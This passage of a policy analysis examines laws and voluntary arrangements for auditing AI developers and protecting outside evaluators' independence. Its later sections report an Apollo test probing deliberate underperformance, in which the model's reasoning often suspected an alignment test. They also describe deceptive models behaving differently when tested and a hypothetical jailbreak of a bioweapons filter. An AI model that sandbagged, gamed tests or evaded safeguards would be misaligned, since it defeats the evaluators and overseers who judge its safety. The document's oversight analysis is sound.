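New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires disclosure but has produced very little of it. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

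*Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool qualifies if its score is the only criterion or outweighs every other one, but not if a recruiter treats the score as one factor among several. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and they do not have to tell anyone what they decided. An employer for which the students found no audit might have had no such software, judged its software to be outside the law, ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and withheld it because it disliked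 the result.

Outsiders can therefore infer little from an employer's silence, as in Ronald Dye's model. The city could remove much of the doubt by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool and, if so, why the law does or does not apply.

Enforcement was also weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know how software has scored them. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

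This uncertainty should be less of a problem for the laws on frontier models. They cover only a few companies, and revenue and computing power are easier to check than a recruiter's reliance on a score. People would notice if a leading developer published no audit under the Illinois law in 2028.

### When is a false claim about an audit illegal?

California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A company would probably break this rule if it announced that outside experts had found no serious biological risk when they had found the opposite, even if the claim appeared only in a press release. The law also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. But the penalty section names only large developers, and the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the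 time. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same wording.

These bans do not cover claims about matters such as bias or accuracy. The main federal rule for those claims is the general ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC used against Evolv. It can also apply to a half-truth, if the omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it quotes one favourable sentence from a critical audit, but usually not if it never mentions the audit.

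A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. That seems plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but it is less of a problem for large developers' risk summaries, which the law requires.

### Should developers have a deadline to respond?

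The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot force anyone to follow them. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. The Secretary must give detailed reasons for any refusal and a timetable for any adoption. The board makes both the recommendation and the reply public.

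The Secretary still makes the decision but must explain it where others can criticise it. The fixed deadline applies to the government department, not to the airline or manufacturer involved in the accident. None of the enacted AI laws in the table sets a comparable deadline for a developer or regulator to answer an outside evaluator.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. All large developers would need an annual audit of whether they followed their frameworks. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets this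 timetable after each assessment:

| Days after the developer receives the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | The developer tells the assessor in writing what it has done or will do about each recommended correction |
| Up to 7 days after that reply | The assessor gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Commerce Department the main findings and the assessor's opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the assessment |

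The assessor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not revise or withhold a finding before officials saw it. A developer that failed to reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

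These deadlines are much shorter than the 90 days in transport, but the public would learn less. The duty to publish covers the assessment but not the developer's reply or the assessor's opinion of that reply, and the bill exempts material sent to the government from freedom of information requests. Readers might learn that an assessor had recommended a new safeguard but never find out whether the company had added it. The Belfer Center's researchers found the same gap when they searched for public responses to outside findings. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring developers to publish their replies, with the same redactions as the assessment.

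The bill would also improve on state law by counting any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt. A company would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the bill's ban on false statements is weaker, covering only inaccurate statements that a developer knowingly makes in the report accompanying a new model, not those in press releases or interviews.

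That weakness matters because the bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). General consumer protection law would remain in force.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could become part of a package eligible for a vote in December. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal.

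### The case against compulsory audits

Opponents of compulsory audits can fairly object that a law cannot require a reliable audit before anyone knows how to perform one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from compulsory audits, which makes their caution about the methods more persuasive.

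Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could therefore be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues still favour audits, but they want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and they want fresh reviews after major releases and incidents.

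Lawmakers also have to decide how much auditors may see. Companies resist giving deep access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how many questions each auditor could ask, how much computing capacity it had, and how far it could see inside the model. More questions and capacity helped more than deeper access when the audit measured bias between two groups, but seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another one. Two of the three experiments used small classifiers rather than large language models, so the results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a single level of access would be too little for some audits and needlessly intrusive for others. The Illinois bill allows for this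 by giving auditors the access that is "reasonably necessary", although companies and auditors may argue over what that means.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but qualified people are scarcer than money. If the few specialists who can test a model for biological or hacking risks spend their time checking whether companies have filed the right documents, they will do less testing. The FRONTIER Act would sharply increase demand for assessors, since each very large developer would need an assessment at least every six months. Its sponsors evidently foresaw a shortage, because the requirement would begin only after the government had licensed an assessor with room for new clients.

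The best-supported objection to mandatory audits is that they can become box-ticking. Gujarat required pollution audits, but many of the reported readings were false. Auditing a company against its own framework has an additional weakness, because a vague framework is easy to follow. If a company promises "appropriate" testing before release, an auditor may have to pass it even if it tested for only one day.

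The FRONTIER Act's second kind of assessment is meant to avoid this by having assessors judge whether the safeguards are good enough. An assessor could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives assessors a strong reason to record problems, even when the developer is paying them. But the bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to make that calculation, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

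California has begun by regulating auditors through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes both laws. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state, keep records for ten years and avoid any financial, business or employment interest likely to impair their objectivity. That wording is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests. A voluntary second tier will give some organisations an official credential. An executive order later that month brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing credentialed evaluators inside frontier AI companies.

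Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit may help a company defend itself in a lawsuit over harm caused by its AI. California may therefore have qualified auditors before its largest developers are required to use them.

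## Which voluntary rules protect evaluators' independence?

No US law now in force makes the developers of advanced AI models hire outside evaluators, so evaluators' independence depends mainly on what developers agree to. A developer can control an evaluation by choosing the evaluator, limiting the questions, limiting access, setting the timetable, editing the report, or ignoring the findings. Several documents and promises from 2026 would reduce that control, but none would eliminate it.

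The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) and the auditing plan by Brundage and colleagues are proposals from outside the companies. OpenAI published a playbook on evaluation methods in May. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI made promises about embedded evaluators in September, and six companies signed an accord at the White House later that month. The table shows how much each of these would reduce a company's control if the company followed it fully.

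| Company's control over | Evaluator Forum letter | Brundage and colleagues' plan | OpenAI's playbook | September promises | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Scope | Partly | Largely | No | No | Partly |
| Access | Largely | Largely | Partly | Largely | No |
| Timing | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Editing | Largely | Largely | No | Largely | No |
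| Response to findings | No | No | No | No | Partly |

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

The Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published its letter on 18 September, six days after the chief executives made their promises. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among those who signed. They did so in a personal capacity, but their employers would gain from better terms. Many other signatories were academics.

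The letter would rule out evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or whose pay depends on their findings. It also asks each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. The company would still choose all the evaluators, but a lenient one would be less useful to it if a stricter one could publicly disagree.

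Evaluators would have full editorial control, except that a company could redact material to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. It would have to do so within a limited time. Without that limit, a company could delay an unfavorable report until after a launch by reviewing it slowly. The intellectual property exception is still broad, and Anthropic could probably have used it to defend many of its redactions to METR's November report.

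Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board, so managers eager to launch could not keep a warning from it. The letter asks for protection against retaliation too, including lawsuits and loss of funding. But it doesn't explain how to protect an evaluator if the company quietly invites someone else next time.

The letter refers to AEF-1 for more detailed terms. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to NPR, the standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that it had only four for OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure showed readers how rushed the test was. Rushed tests are not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just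 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

### Stopping companies from shopping for auditors

Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to audit whole AI companies, not just their models. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The plan has four levels of assurance. All advanced AI would start at the lowest, and the leading developers would soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word.

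Under the plan, auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. For example, if every auditor insisted on the same access and publication rights, a company could not get a softer report by hiring the one that accepted the most redactions.

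Standard terms would not prevent an auditor from judging leniently. The plan therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but policymakers would have to create it, so the plan's strongest protection is not really voluntary.

Auditors could set their own criteria and widen the audit's scope if new problems emerged, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had seven agreed questions. Companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

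The plan also gives companies commercial reasons to take part. Governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, and require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A developer that wanted a large health or defence contract would then lose money by refusing an audit.

### OpenAI's rules for a good test

OpenAI's playbook is mostly about whether a test result supports the claim based on it. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Each kind of claim needs a different *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. The playbook advises evaluators to use the strongest credible harness when measuring a model's best performance, but usually to keep the harness fixed when comparing models. When testing safeguards, it advises them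 to match the strongest attacker they are worried about.

Under the playbook, reports should state the harness, the computing budget, and which safeguards were on. Evaluators should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, test answers in the training data, and deliberate underperformance. The playbook allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. If every report included this information, a company would find it harder to pass off a weak test as a reassuring one.

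The playbook does not give evaluators a right to publish or commit OpenAI to act on their findings. It also gives OpenAI some influence over methods, because the company asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on getting the best performance. This influence is less worrying than it sounds, because a stronger harness usually makes a model look more capable and so would tend to produce a more alarming result in a test for dangerous abilities.

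### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to improve AI models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. These promises and the two companies' statements on editorial independence covered access and editing. Each company could still choose the evaluator, set the timetable and decide how to respond.

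In October, after the dispute over editing, Anthropic published more detailed principles. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. METR comes closest to meeting all four conditions. SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's approval, and Faculty's independence is doubtful because Anthropic funds its work.

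Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot replace them with examiners it prefers. METR cannot order Anthropic to change its practices, and it can work inside the company only with Anthropic's consent.

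OpenAI's November agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI chose the subject of each evaluation but left some of the questions to the evaluators. METR, for example, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI says its own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That project is therefore closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

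The rules on staff contact are particularly weak. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may discourage employees from reporting something the company would rather hide. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

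OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. According to Reuters, METR had asked for more a month earlier, proposing private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had clearly fallen short of Altman's promise, but welcomed the programme because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily.

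### One page from the White House

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

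The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main commitments, under which an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A company could meet this standard with a filter that worked as its designers intended but was too weak to stop a determined attacker.

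The accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also has no rules on payment, access or publication, so a company could probably comply by hiring a consultant for a short review under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The signatories promise to meet and develop standards, and they say in the accord that it "may make sense" to turn its commitments into law.

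The accord's most useful feature is the board committee, which will receive the outside evaluators' reports and must ensure that the company fixes "any issues identified". Directors would then find it hard to claim they had not known about a problem. But the company can still decide what counts as an issue, and the accord does not set a deadline for fixes or require them before release.

### How much access does an evaluator need?

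Which voluntary rules protect evaluators' independence depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. In simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the least access saw only the model's answers. Those with more access also saw its raw scores or word probabilities, and those with still more saw its internal activity at each layer. The size of the auditor's neural network represented its computing capacity.

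| Auditor's task | Models tested | Questions | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure bias between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More questions and computing capacity |
| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Internal access, especially to early layers |
| Detect a lie | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one internal layer |

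Extra questions help so much in measuring bias because they reduce sampling error. If a model selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and an auditor tests 50 of each, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about 9.5 percentage points. That is almost as large as the 10-point gap itself. With 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the standard error falls to about one point, even if the auditor never looks inside the model.

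A swapped answer, which the model gave to a different question, can look normal. The layers closest to the input helped auditors most to detect it, probably because they keep the clearest trace of the question the model actually received.

Auditors were much better at detecting lies when they could see one internal layer, but deeper access added little. More examples and larger auditor networks helped modestly. More computing capacity still helped with kinds of lies that were not in the auditors' training, but more access sometimes did not.

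These results could help in negotiations over access. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internal activity could instead let evaluators ask more questions and use more computing power. That would be a reasonable trade for a bias audit but a poor one for detecting swapped answers. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to a large company's newest model, because the researchers knew the right answer in every case, which a real auditor would not, and because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

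### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that giving outsiders access to a company does not guarantee useful results. An evaluator with an office, a company laptop and access to every model can still run a bad test, and the public might trust the evaluator's conclusion too much because the access sounds impressive.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, shows how better access can make a conclusion less certain. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, showing little sign that it would deliberately underperform. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. An evaluator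 without access to that reasoning would have been more reassured by the answers.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognises a test and differently once in use. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to models' internal activity to detect this. The study of lies gives some support to that idea, but a detector that works on familiar lies may miss new ones. Evaluators therefore need both permission to use their detector and evidence that it works on the kind of deception they are worried about.

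Access to the model is also not enough to judge the company's safety practices. Apollo Research points out that risk can depend as much on whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour as on the model itself. Examining the model would not show an evaluator, for example, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts at weekends.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

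Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, and evaluators also have information to protect. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define a privacy problem as one side needing information that the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when it runs in both directions. For example, an evaluator may need to know how a developer trained its model, while the developer wants to see the test questions so it can check the result.

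An evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers usually has to send the test questions to those servers. If the developer records the questions, they can end up in training data and spoil the test for later models. Bucknall and colleagues say this risk is why the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, evaluated OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld another set. Tests on weapons or hacking are also sensitive because their questions may contain dangerous information.

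Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identification number, so an evaluator can check which version it tested without learning how the company built it. The developer could strengthen this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. Matching hashes from the test and the launch would show that the files were the same, but customers would still need proof that the company was running that file.

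Bucknall and colleagues also explore cryptographic and hardware methods that could hide more. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the owner should not be able to read. The developer could load the model and the evaluator the questions, and only the score would come out. This would suit an automated test but not an expert looking for new jailbreaks, who has to read the answers and keep changing the questions. Enclaves can also have security flaws, so a developer might hesitate to trust one with its most valuable model.

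Evaluators mostly rely on ordinary precautions for now. Outside experts advise METR on its security, and METR tests its defences at least once a year (METR 2026). Automated systems escalate any security alert that remains unresolved for 12 hours. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR's embedded team because it fears leaks by evaluators who also work for other companies. Separately, even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read, though the auditors would then need a way to check the summary.

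All these methods make it safer to let evaluators see secrets, but they do not determine what evaluators can tell the public. Even if an enclave protected a model perfectly, the contract could still let the developer suppress the score.

### A safeguard fails five days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. The Sunday before, an outside evaluator finds a prompt pattern that gets past the biological weapons filter in 45 of 50 attempts. The company can probably repair the filter by Wednesday, but the evaluator would then need a week to test the repair properly. The table shows what each arrangement would require if it covered this test.

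| Arrangement | What the company would have to do | What the evaluator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator Forum letter | Let the evaluator warn the board directly | The finding, after limited redactions |
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | Give the board the full report | A summary or redacted report |
| OpenAI's playbook | No stated duty | Whatever the contract allows |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | No stated duty | The finding, after narrow redactions |
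| Anthropic's terms for SecureBio | No stated duty | The finding, if Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI's terms for Apollo | No stated duty | The finding, after redactions of confidential information |
| White House accord | Report to a board committee and fix the problem, with no deadline | Nothing guaranteed |

The company could release the model on Friday under all of these arrangements. Under the accord, it could tell the board committee that engineers had repaired the filter and that the evaluator would check it later. Under the Evaluator Forum's conditions, a director might hear the evaluator's side on Monday and press the chief executive to wait, but the chief executive would not have to agree.

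Freedom to publish would be of limited help. A responsible evaluator would not describe the jailbreak before the company had fixed it, and reviewing the text for secrets could take more than five days. The evaluator could try to publish one sentence before Friday saying that it had found a serious weakness and had been unable to verify the fix. That would put real pressure on the company, but an evaluator that depended on the company for future access might hesitate.

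More time would probably help most. If the evaluator had started 20 business days before launch, as AEF-1 recommends, and had found the jailbreak in the first week, the company would have had about three weeks to repair the filter and have the evaluator retest it. An earlier start would make it much easier for the company to fix the problem before launch, though it could still refuse.

A company could give the evaluator more power by promising in its safety framework not to release a model until the evaluator had retested any serious safeguard failure. California could then enforce that promise under SB 53. None of the five documents calls for such a promise, and a company that made one could later rewrite its framework.
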